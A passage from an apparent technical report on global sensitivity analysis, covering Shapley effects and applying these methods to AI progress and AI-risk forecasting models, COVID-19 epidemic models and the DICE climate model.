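If X₂ is known, the best prediction of Y is ρX₂, which has variance ρ², so the first-order index of X₂ is ρ². Its total index is zero because knowing X₁ leaves no uncertainty in Y. X₁ has a first-order index of 1 and a total index of 1 − ρ².

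With a correlation of 0.8, the polls have a first-order index of 0.64. They would be useful to someone who couldn't observe X₁ directly, even though changing the poll numbers in the model would not change the output. Iooss and Prieur generalize from this example that an input with a total index of zero but a positive first-order index matters only through its correlation with other inputs.

### Shapley effects

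Analysts who want to give each input a single share of the output variance can use Shapley effects. These effects come from a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Art Owen applied the formula to variance with independent inputs in 2014. Song, Nelson and Staum analyzed the dependent case and named the measure in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016).

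Imagine learning the inputs one at a time in a random order. Each input gets credit for the variance that disappears when it becomes known, and its Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders. If v(u) is the share of variance that vanishes when the set of inputs u is known, the Shapley effect of input i among k inputs is

Shᵢ = Σ [ |u|! × (k − |u| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(u with i) − v(u) ]

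The sum runs over every set u of inputs that excludes i, and |u| is the number of inputs in u. The factor in front is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in u come before i.

With two inputs there are only two orders. For Y = X₁:

| Order of learning | Credit to X₁ | Credit to X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, then X₂ | 1 | 0 |
| X₂, then X₁ | 1 − ρ² | ρ² |
| Average | 1 − ρ²/2 | ρ²/2 |

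The polls therefore get 0.32 when the correlation is 0.8, and the strength of the response gets 0.68.

Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1, with or without correlation. According to Owen and Prieur, Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions: (1) the shares add up to the whole, (2) inputs that contribute equally to every set get equal shares, (3) an input that never adds anything gets nothing, and (4) if two games are added together, so are their shares. The polls get a share despite the third condition because they add information whenever X₁ is unknown.

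If the inputs are independent, Shapley effects divide each interaction equally among the inputs in it, so an input's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices. It is halfway between them when all interactions are between pairs. In the sixteen-run model with independent inputs, strength has a Shapley effect of 0.43, the trigger 0.40, and form and lag 0.09 each. Correlation can move the effect outside that range. In Iooss and Prieur's model Y = X₁ + X₂ × X₃, with a correlation of about 0.71 between X₁ and X₃, the first-order and total indices of X₃ are both 0.25, but its Shapley effect is 0.29.

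Shapley effects also can't distinguish interaction from dependence. When strength and trigger have a correlation of 0.6, strength's Shapley effect is 0.44, almost the same as the 0.43 it has without correlation, but its first-order index rises from 0.34 to 0.63 and its total index falls from 0.52 to 0.24. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists this as a limitation. Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, extend the method to measure interactions separately. An analyst who reports Shapley effects should at least report the first-order and total indices with them.

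#### What they cost

The exact formula needs v(u) for every set of inputs, which is impractical for a model with 33 inputs. Song and colleagues' algorithm reduces the computation by sampling m random orders of the inputs. With the settings that Iooss and Prieur describe, it takes 3m(k − 1) model runs for k inputs, plus some runs to estimate the total variance. For 33 inputs and 10,000 orders, that is 960,000 runs, compared with 35,000 for a typical set of Sobol indices. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) describes a method that takes only N(k + 1) runs, or 34,000 for N = 1,000, but it requires independent inputs, and correlated inputs are the main reason to use Shapley effects.

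Iooss and Prieur used a surrogate to reduce computation when they studied ultrasonic inspection of a weld. The model had 11 uncertain inputs, seven of which were the directions of the metal's grain in neighboring regions, with correlations as high as 0.96. They fitted the surrogate to 500 model runs and evaluated it 300,000 times. An earlier study that treated the inputs as independent had found one of the metal's elastic coefficients influential, with an effect above 9 percent. In the new analysis, that coefficient's Shapley effect was below 3 percent, while two of the grain directions had effects above 20 percent each.

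Correlation may not explain all of this change, because the earlier study used total Sobol indices and a different surrogate. But Iooss and Prieur also tested their result directly by fixing the three least influential inputs. The Shapley effects of these inputs added up to about 6 percent, and fixing them reduced the surrogate's output variance by 5.3 percent.

### Credit without a causal role

Critics object that Shapley effects can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Specialists call this "Shapley's joke", and the opinion polls are an example. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different division that always gives zero to such an input. This division also averages over the orders in which the inputs could be learned, but it gives some orders more weight, so that shared variance goes mostly to the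 inputs that contribute more on their own.

Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects can disagree even about inputs that the model uses. Herin and colleagues analyze Y = X₁ + βX₂ + X₃, where X₂ and X₃ are correlated and all three inputs have a variance of 1. With β = 3 and a correlation close to 1, X₂ and X₃ have Shapley effects of 0.47 each, but proportional marginal effects of 0.85 and 0.09. The equal split makes sense for someone deciding what to measure, because two inputs that move together are equally informative. The unequal split better reflects the equation, in which X₂ has three times the weight of X₃. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends using both methods.

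However, a share of zero doesn't prove that an input has no causal role in the real world. Public worry might make governments respond strongly. Raising it would then lower the risk, even though the model calculates risk from the strength of the response and doesn't use worry. Or worry and strong responses might both follow from some visible accident, and raising worry alone would not lower the risk. The correlation, and therefore every index in this section, would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an assumption about causes.

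#### Choosing the correlation

The sign of a correlation can be just as uncertain. A cautious society might respond early and strongly, but a society that ignores the danger for years might also panic and clamp down hard, while one that acts early might settle for a mild compromise. This would make the correlation between early and strong responses negative. The sixteen-run model gives these indices for correlations of −0.6, 0 and 0.6:

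| Input | First-order, −0.6 | First-order, 0 | First-order, 0.6 | Shapley, −0.6 | Shapley, 0 | Shapley, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Trigger | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Form | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Lag | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

With the negative correlation, the output variance is 98 squared points, compared with 185 for independent inputs and 257 for the positive correlation. On the first-order index, strength and trigger fall slightly behind form and lag, because a strong response now tends to come late and the two effects roughly cancel. Strength and trigger still have the largest Shapley effects. Assuming independence can therefore misstate both the variance and the first-order ranking, so an analyst who doesn't know the correlation should try both a positive and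 a negative one.

Analysts can sometimes avoid correlated inputs by modeling their common cause. In the positive case, that cause would be how cautious a society is, with two equally likely values. If the trigger and the strength each match it about 89 percent of the time, independently of each other, their correlation is again 0.6. The analyst treats the mismatches as separate random inputs. All the inputs are then independent, so the standard decomposition works again. Caution has a first-order index of 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 for strength. Researchers might be able to study a society's caution years before it responds to anything.

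## What sensitivity analyses of AI models have found

The best-documented global sensitivity analysis of an AI model is about how fast AI will improve, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The speed of progress is relevant to the risk of catastrophe because it determines how much time society has to notice danger and react.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates Sobol indices for a model of a software-driven intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI progress keeps accelerating because AI does the research, even if computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

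In this model, AI progress helps AI research by improving capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labor doesn't grow.

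Improvements also get harder to find. To keep accelerating, each doubling of cumulative research input must produce more than one doubling of efficiency. It must also more than double the ceiling that human-only tasks put on total research. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings in each case the efficiency returns and the capability returns, and estimates them from growth rates:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth / research input growth

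capability returns = (tail index × software share × time-horizon growth) / [(1 − substitution elasticity) × research input growth]

An explosion occurs if both are above 1. The six inputs are:

| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | growth in AI work per unit of computing power | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| Research input growth | growth in staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
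| Tail index | how quickly research work thins out as tasks get longer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| Substitution elasticity | how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
| Software share | part of time-horizon growth due to better software, not more computing power | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth | growth in the length of task that AI completes half the time | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

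A growth rate of g multiplies a quantity by e^g each year, so 0.92 means efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. The time horizons come from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and have doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

At the baseline values, the efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45, which is only just enough for an explosion. Tadepalli then draws all six inputs at random 200,000 times. The efficiency and capability conditions both hold in 49 percent of draws, only the capability condition holds in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent.

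#### The total index behind the table

The indices measure how much the inputs contribute to the variance of a yes-or-no output, whether a draw results in an explosion. Tadepalli reports that knowing the value of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of that variance on average, and knowing the values of the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent.

The second figure gives the total index for efficiency growth, which the paper doesn't list. Learning every other input would leave 76 percent of the variance, so the total index is 0.76. The first-order index is 0.45, and the difference, 31 percent of the variance, comes from interactions between efficiency growth and other inputs.

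Most of this interaction seems to be with research input growth. An analyst who knew both growth rates would be unsure only about whether the capability condition also holds, which it does in 49 of every 56 draws that meet the efficiency condition. The remaining variance would be 0.56 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.061, about a quarter of the original 0.25. Learning both growth rates would therefore remove about 75 percent of the variance, while their first-order indices add up to only 56 percent. The difference, about 20 percent of the variance, is due to their interaction.

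The two growth rates interact because the efficiency condition depends only on which is larger. Research input growth is always between 0.64 and 1.15, so its exact value matters only when efficiency growth is also in that range. Its total index must be at least about 0.3, compared with a first-order index of 0.11. Tadepalli's advice to measure efficiency growth first is sound, but measuring research input growth as well would help more than a reader would expect from the table.

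Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, almost none are explosions, because efficiency growth there is below nearly every possible value of research input growth. In the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth, 85 percent of draws are explosions, because the efficiency condition always holds there and the capability condition holds 85 percent of the time.

#### Four inputs that look negligible

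The other four inputs have first-order indices of 0.02 or less, but fixing all four at their baseline values would raise the share of explosions from 49 to 56 percent. The capability returns would then never fall below about 2.6, so every draw would meet the capability condition.

A tornado diagram would have shown zero-length bars for the tail index, substitution elasticity, software share and time-horizon growth, because setting any one of them alone to its lowest value doesn't prevent an explosion. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the lowest tail index reduces the capability returns to 1.37 and the lowest substitution elasticity reduces them to 1.35. But setting any two of the tail index, substitution elasticity and software share to their lowest values reduces the returns below 1.

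The baseline is also optimistic. Median capability returns across the draws are 2.01, compared with 3.45 at the baseline, mainly because the baseline tail index and substitution elasticity are in the upper parts of their ranges.

#### What the 49 percent depends on

The 49 percent figure is the share of draws in which an explosion occurred, using distributions meant to span the published evidence. Much of that evidence is weak, and Tadepalli warns against reading the figure as the probability of an explosion.

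The baseline result depends on a judgment about how to weight the evidence on efficiency. Tadepalli averages four published growth rates. A rate of 1.17, based on the falling cost of running AI models, gets half the weight because it measures the right quantity. Rates of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, which come from research on training, get a sixth each. With equal weights, the average would fall from 0.92 to 0.79, the efficiency returns would be 0.92, and the baseline would no longer be an explosion.

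The range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, also excludes the lowest of the four estimates. Its width reflects the average margin of error within each source, not the disagreement between sources. If each draw instead used one of the four sources picked at random, the efficiency condition would, by a rough calculation, hold in 57 percent of draws instead of 56. Efficiency growth would lead the ranking even more clearly, because fewer draws would fall where research input growth can change the result.

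Tadepalli's assumption that the inputs are independent is more doubtful. It rests on their coming from unrelated data sources, but the quantities themselves can still be related. Hiring researchers faster should make efficiency grow faster, as the model's equations imply. If the logs of the two growth rates had a correlation of 0.5, research input growth would explain less than 1 percent of the variance in the log of the efficiency returns, down from 15 percent. Faster hiring would raise the efficiency growth needed for an explosion, but it would also suggest faster efficiency growth, and the two effects would nearly cancel.

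Tadepalli names computing power for experiments as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so the ranking can't show whether experiments matter more than efficiency growth.

### A forecast with eight parameters

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, estimates when AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research and development. Its model simplifies the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to 8 and gives a median estimate of 2032.

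The note's sensitivity chart plots the median year of 99 percent automation against each parameter in turn. The two parameters that delay 99 percent automation the most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find, which ranges from 0.3 to 1, and the slowness of automation, which ranges from 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50 to 73 percent of tasks automated takes a 4.5-fold gain in efficiency at a slowness of 1.5 and a 67-fold gain at 4.2.

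For each curve in the chart, Kwa varies one parameter and samples the others from their distributions, whereas one-at-a-time analysis would hold them at a base case. Each curve is therefore close to the main effect that underlies a first-order Sobol index, with medians in place of means. Like that index, it can miss interactions between parameters.

Kwa notes that the median date reaches 2036 only when slowness exceeds 3.6, and that a value of 0.9 for diminishing returns gives a date of only 2034. He concludes that a date after 2036 would need high values of both. The chart doesn't quite support this, because when slowness is 3.6 and the median is about 2036, roughly half of the runs have later dates, and some of those runs may not have strongly diminishing returns. A plot of the date against both parameters together would show whether both need to be high.

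The growth rate of software efficiency has the largest sensitivity index in Tadepalli's analysis. Kwa's chart can't rank this parameter because Kwa fixes its January 2026 value at fivefold a year, while Tadepalli varies it from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Kwa does list the measurement of algorithmic progress as a key uncertainty. The two measures of efficiency growth are not identical, and one model predicts a date while the other predicts whether an explosion occurs.

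Computing power and human labor also follow fixed paths, with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterward. A government might well restrict computing power to slow AI development, but the chart can't show how much that would matter. Kwa says that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The forecast therefore includes a societal response only as an exception and not as an input.

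### The shape of growth in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project describes the sensitivity analysis of its own, larger model as basic. The model's first major milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone's date depends most on the current doubling time of AI's time horizon, the time horizon an automated coder would need, and whether successive doublings get easier or harder.

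How quickly AI gets better at choosing which research to pursue dominates the time from the automated coder to superintelligence. The model's parameters therefore rank differently for this output than for the time until the automated coder arrives. The time until the automated coder determines how long society has to prepare, and the time from then to superintelligence determines how long it has to react once AI can do all the coding.

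METR's note points out that the growth-shape parameter alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the first doubling of the time horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, the same time or 10 percent more time than the one before:

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 15 doublings |
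|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 33 months | 40 months |
| Same length | 50 months | 75 months |
| 10% longer | 80 months | 159 months |

(The full model relates doublings to computing power and software progress instead of directly to time.)

The shape of growth interacts with the required time horizon, because it matters more when the target is farther away. With the values that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project preferred in December 2025, changing from accelerating to plain exponential growth delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by only five years, from 2029 to 2034.

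Later revisions informally test the ranking. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months and the required time horizon from three years to one. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland cut the doubling time only to 4.5 months, but his median moved about as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030. One likely reason is that a shorter doubling time saves more time when more doublings remain. The forecasters also added data from new AI models, so these shifts don't isolate the effect of any one parameter.

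#### A new measure changes the ranking

Later in 2026, the forecasters made the growth-shape parameter less important by changing the model. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds two other ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The forecasters give uplift the most weight, partly because they are less uncertain about the uplift an automated coder would provide than about the time horizon it would need.

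The update includes a three-parameter version of the uplift method, which assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. These estimates imply 4.2 more doublings, which would take 21 months. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, the total would be 18 months. The shape of growth now matters little because so few doublings remain.

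Other values mentioned in the update are enough for a rough tornado:

| Input changed | Alternative values | Months remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift now | 1.04 or 4 | 44 or 13 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 32 | 25 |

The current uplift has by far the longest bar, in large part because of the value of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound. The milestone is the same as before, but the most influential input has changed from the shape of future growth to something researchers can study today.

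The update also makes all the forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some forecasters had assumed there would be none. The shared condition makes the forecasts easier to compare, but their range of dates no longer accounts for a societal response.

### Catastrophe models and the missing response

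No global sensitivity analysis of an AI catastrophe model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have ranked the trigger, strength, lag or form of a societal response. Davidson's and Gan's checks vary one parameter at a time, so they aren't global. The Analytica model samples the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises, none of which is a trigger or a lag. Other recent models include some of the parts needed for such a ranking.

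*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates Borgonovo's delta, a global sensitivity measure, for four risk factors in nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The paper finds that no single factor explains the distribution of total risk and concludes that all four contribute similarly. This inference is weak, because in the sixteen-run model no single input explains most of the variance either, yet the first-order index of strength is almost five times that of the lag. The paper also finds that the spread in total risk usually grows as the AI becomes more capable, so a ranking of factors for today's AI models may not hold for later ones.

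*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a regulator's response in detail but doesn't vary it. The response is triggered when the rate of AI incidents reaches 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25, and it gets stronger at each level. The regulator's measures have fixed strengths and durations. For example, an audit cuts a developer's research efficiency by 15 percent for three rounds of the simulation. The regulator normally has to wait eight rounds before ordering another audit, but an emergency investigation can start at once.

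All the reported runs use the same regulator. The code also includes a stricter version and a more permissive one. As with Sahoo's three scenarios, though, switching between whole versions would not separate the effects of the thresholds from those of the measures. Ranking parameters by their effect on the probability of catastrophe would also require a different output, because the simulation models only how companies, evaluators and regulators interact.

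Some economic work takes the probability of AI catastrophe as an input instead of calculating it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out scenarios with different probabilities of catastrophe and examines how high a risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. A response to the risk could affect the result only by changing the input probability.

Gan's models calculate the probability of catastrophe, and they show how the features of a response can depend on assumptions that don't seem to be part of it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides the hazard into a state hazard, from running AI systems at their current level, and a step hazard, from moving to a more capable level. In the paper's scenario, the two hazards are equal when development runs at full speed. A pause eliminates the step hazard immediately. The state hazard continues, but safety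 research reduces it by 8.3 percent a month.

A pause in this model is therefore a response that cuts the hazard by 50 percent at first and, if research continues at the same rate, by 82 percent after a year. The split between the two hazards determines both the initial strength and the form:

| State hazard's share of the total | Cut when the pause starts | Cut after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 93% |
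| 50% (Gan's scenario) | 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 20% | 72% |

Gan describes the equal split as part of the scenario, not a measurement. The 8.3 percent comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgment that its preferred regime would reduce the chance of AI takeover to about 40 percent. Fixing both numbers and varying only the timing of a pause would leave out much of the uncertainty about how well the pause works.

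Another fixed assumption is when the dangerous period ends. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same kind of hazard, counts danger only until the takeoff is complete, because AI still under human control might then help align its successors. In the model, any response that arrives later prevents nothing. If the danger continued past that point, a late response could still help, and the lag might rank quite differently.

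## Evidence from epidemic and climate models with policy responses

Epidemic and climate models also combine a growing danger with a policy response, and researchers have run global sensitivity analyses on several of them. In the epidemic models, the timing and strength of the response are often among the most influential inputs.

### CovidSim

CovidSim, developed at Imperial College London, simulates the spread of COVID-19 from person to person. In March 2020 it helped move the UK government from pursuing herd immunity to suppressing the virus. In its suppression scenarios, social distancing and school closures begin when weekly new intensive-care cases exceed one threshold and stop when they fall below a lower one.

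The CovidSim code has 940 inputs. In 2021, a team of computational scientists from the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published an analysis that narrowed these down in stages. Many inputs, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from CovidSim's developers, the team chose 60 inputs to test and gave each a uniform distribution over a range. It then used adaptive sampling, which starts with very few values of each input and adds more only where they seem to change the output. The final analysis kept the 19 inputs that received extra values at least once, used 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, and calculated Sobol indices from a polynomial surrogate. The first cut relied partly on judgment, and the analysis gives no evidence about the 880 inputs that the team never varied.

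| | Strict scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly intensive-care cases that start and stop the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| People infected by each case at the outset | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Amplification of input uncertainty | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Variance from the three leading inputs, acting alone | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance from all 19 inputs, acting alone | just under 80% | about 90% |

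Amplification here is the coefficient of variation of the predicted deaths divided by the average coefficient of variation of the inputs, which was 0.195. A model that simply multiplied 19 independent inputs with that much variation would have a factor of about five, so a factor of three is not alarming. The absolute spread is more informative. In the strict scenario, Imperial originally predicted 8,700 deaths, while the mean across the new runs was almost twice as high and the tail reached five or six times that prediction.

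The same three inputs had the most influence in both scenarios. The latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, mattered most at the very beginning. After that, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before case isolation dominated. The effectiveness of social distancing corresponds closely to the strength of a response. The isolation delay corresponds less closely to the response lag, because it seems to describe how soon sick people isolate, not how soon the government acts.

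The team fixed the intensive-care thresholds within each scenario, so the sensitivity indices don't measure how much those thresholds matter. The predictions differed greatly between the scenarios, and neither scenario's range captured the UK's actual deaths well. The thresholds and the initial infection rate changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more, but it does show that the choice of scenario can affect the predictions more than the most influential inputs within a scenario.

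### Timing against strength in an epidemic

*Is Time to Intervention in the COVID-19 Outbreak Really Important?* (Borgonovo and Lu, 2020) ranks the inputs of a simpler model of Italy's first wave. The date of intervention was four times as important as quarantine and eight times as important as intrinsic features of the pandemic. Borgonovo adds in a Bocconi University article about the study, *Statistics shows early lockdown measures are our best weapons against Covid*, that the inputs interact little.

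The later version of this work, *Global sensitivity analysis in epidemiological modeling* (Lu and Borgonovo, 2023), has less one-sided results. It used early data from Italy and the United States and tried both independent and correlated inputs. The quarantine rate and the intervention date were both key drivers of total infections and were involved in the most important interactions. The evidence therefore supports studying timing and strength together more than it supports a fixed ratio of four to one.

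The ratio would also depend on the input ranges. *Direction of impact for explainable risk assessment modeling*, which uses the same kind of model, varies the intervention date from March 8 to March 15, 2020, and the quarantine rate by 30 percent in either direction, but the infection rate and the latent time by only 10 percent. Giving response inputs wider ranges could account for part of their lead over biological inputs, though the wider ranges may be reasonable if the biology is better known.

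*Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* (2020) compares an intervention's strength, timing and form one at a time. It finds that shifting a strong intervention by five days changes cumulative cases more than threefold, as expected if cases double about every three days. How long the intervention takes to build up has only a minor effect if the midpoint stays on the same date. The sixteen-run model behaves similarly, so form matters there mainly because both forms start on the same date and so have different midpoints.

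The strength of a policy response depends partly on the public. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* examines four ways of lifting restrictions and finds that the share of people who comply and the ability to trace infected people are crucial. Intermittent lockdowns kept intensive care within safe limits in only a small region of the input space.

Some study designs can't show whether the policy response or the disease itself matters more. *Estimating the relative importance of epidemiological and behavioural parameters*, a study of mpox, calculates total Sobol indices for biological and behavioral inputs in two analyses and for public health measures in two others. Each analysis fixes the inputs it doesn't study, so an index of 0.4 in one and 0.2 in another would not mean the first input matters twice as much. Each result also averages only 15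 random runs, and the remaining noise can inflate total indices.

A one-at-a-time ranking can still hold when inputs vary more widely. For Italy's third wave, *A Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model with Spline-Based Identification of Time-Varying Transmission* (2026) changes each input by 5 percent and finds that the speed at which patients move through hospitals has the largest effect on peak hospitalizations. Hospital inputs remain in the top five under Morris screening over ranges of 30 percent in either direction.

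### The DICE climate model

DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is economist William Nordhaus's model of how economic growth causes warming and how warming reduces economic output. It represents policy as a schedule of emission cuts, which cost money now and prevent damage later.

Butler, Reed and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, calculated Sobol indices for several such schedules. They kept each schedule fixed while the other inputs varied, so society in these runs never reacts to unexpectedly fast warming. Slides by one of the team, Reed (2012), in *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model*, give figures from over eight million combinations of 31 inputs. The output is the total cost of damage and emission cuts, in present value. Each cell shows the first-order index and then the total index, and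 a dash means that the slides list no figure:

| Input | Little action this century | CO₂ limited to double its preindustrial level | Warming limited to 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the damage function | 11%, 59% | 10%, 34% | – |
| Warming from a doubling of CO₂ | 8%, 46% | 13%, 38% | 9%, 18% |
| Savings rate | 6%, 38% | 21%, 44% | 34%, 48% |
| Initial productivity growth | 4%, 31% | – | – |
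| Initial price of carbon-free energy | – | – | 9%, 14% |
| Participation in emission cuts | – | – | 3%, 7% |

With little action, interactions between parameters are very large. The damage exponent explains 11 percent of the variance on its own and 59 percent when its interactions are included. It interacts strongly because damage depends on warming raised to that exponent. Increasing the exponent from 2 to 3 doubles the damage term at 2 degrees of warming and triples it at 3 degrees, so the exponent matters more when warming is greater.

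Under the 2°C policy, this interaction has less effect because there is less warming. According to Reed, the savings rate accounts for 34 percent of the variance, half of the first-order total, which implies that interactions cause about a third of the variance. Inputs that describe the policy, such as participation, begin to matter only under this policy. An analyst who ranked them under a weak policy might wrongly conclude that they never matter.

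Participation is also a factor in Butler and colleagues' *Inaction and climate stabilization uncertainties lead to severe economic risks* (2014), which attributes the variance in costs under the doubled-CO₂ policy to participation, the climate's response to CO₂, and the price of cleaner energy. More than 90 percent of the sampled cases cost more than the reference case of 1.2 trillion dollars, and the worst case cost over 60 trillion.

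#### The same model, one input at a time

Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, compared a global analysis with Nordhaus's one-at-a-time results. Nordhaus had selected eight inputs and raised each by one to six standard deviations. Productivity growth had by far the largest effect on emissions in 2105, but the effect did not grow steadily with the size of the increase. Raising productivity growth by one standard deviation increased emissions by 62 percent, raising it by four increased them by 445 percent, and raising it by six increased them by only 29 percent.

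The parameter ranking for the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more ton of emissions, also changed with the step size. The damage coefficient always ranked first, but the climate's response to CO₂ ranked second at a step of one standard deviation, third at two, and second again at three.

When Anderson and colleagues varied the eight inputs together, interactions between pairs caused 42 percent of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61 percent of the variance in emissions. The strongest interaction for emissions was between the damage coefficient and the climate's response to CO₂. In the one-at-a-time table, neither input changes emissions by more than 3 percent. (The table gives identical figures for both, which may be a copying error.)

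Anderson and colleagues then varied all 51 of the model's inputs by 10 percent in either direction, using 10,000 runs and Borgonovo's delta. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked first for any of the five outputs. For the social cost of carbon, the most influential input was the elasticity of capital, which sets how much extra capital adds to production. Nordhaus's eight included the inputs ranked third and fifth, but also those ranked 26th, 32nd and 36th.

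Nordhaus based his ranges on what was known about each input, while the later analysis gave all 51 inputs a range of 10 percent around their base values, so its results don't prove that he chose badly. Under the 10 percent rule, an input with a base value of zero, such as the linear term in the damage function, doesn't vary at all and so can't have any influence. That term tied for last place with eight other inputs, including all four that describe participation in emission cuts. Reed, who set separate bounds for each input, found that participation did matter under the 2°C policy.

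### The dispute over the Stern Review

The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the UK government led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for early and deep emission cuts. Much of the argument that followed concerned the discount rate, which converts future costs into present ones:

r = ρ + α × g

Here ρ is the rate at which future welfare is discounted simply because it comes later, α measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Anderson and colleagues put the resulting discount rate at 1.4 percent a year for the Stern Review and 5 percent for Nordhaus. A dollar of damage in 100 years counts as 25 cents today at the Stern Review's rate and less than one cent at Nordhaus's.

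Nordhaus and the Stern team each tested their conclusions by changing a few assumptions at a time. In 2010, Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice D'Hombres criticized both for this, arguing that the sensitivity analyses supported neither side's conclusions. Such methods were normal in the field. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling*, searched the journal *Climatic Change* and found 230 papers with "sensitivity" in the title, abstract or keywords. None used a global method, although some were about the climate's sensitivity rather than a model's.

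According to Anderson and colleagues, the Stern team argued that a low discount rate and strong fairness between generations are the correct basis for policy. On this view, ρ is an ethical choice and shouldn't be sampled like an unknown physical quantity. Their critics preferred to match market interest rates. Nordhaus showed why ρ and α have to be judged together. If ρ falls to the Stern Review's 0.1 percent but α rises to 2 to keep the interest rate near 5 percent, the social cost of carbon in DICE is only about a tenth of the Stern Review's.

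A global analysis would have exposed this interaction, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute. The one Anderson and colleagues ran varied ρ by only 10 percent around Nordhaus's 1.5 percent, so it didn't cover the competing value of 0.1 percent. A range covering both values would probably have put discounting near the top of the ranking and shown readers the source of the disagreement before critics did. Saltelli (2016) recommends that modelers anticipate outside criticism in this way.

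### What carries over to AI

Delay matters so much in an epidemic because the danger keeps multiplying while society waits. The sixteen-run model understates this effect because its hazard grows in a straight line. If the hazard instead grows exponentially at a rate g, then

hazard when the response starts = trigger × exp(g × lag)

Raising the trigger from 4 to 12 percent triples the hazard at the start of the response, whatever the growth rate. Lengthening the lag from one year to three doubles it if the hazard doubles every two years, but multiplies it by 16 if the hazard doubles every six months. The two changes have equal effects when the doubling time is about 15 months. With faster growth, the lag matters more than the trigger, which reverses their order in the sixteen-run model. An analyst of AI risk should therefore vary the growth rate together with the lag.

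The parallel is limited because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. With a six-month doubling time, a 12 percent trigger and a three-year lag, the probability of catastrophe exceeds 99 percent before the response begins, so further delay can barely raise it. Deaths and economic losses can keep rising with delay until they approach the size of the population or the economy.

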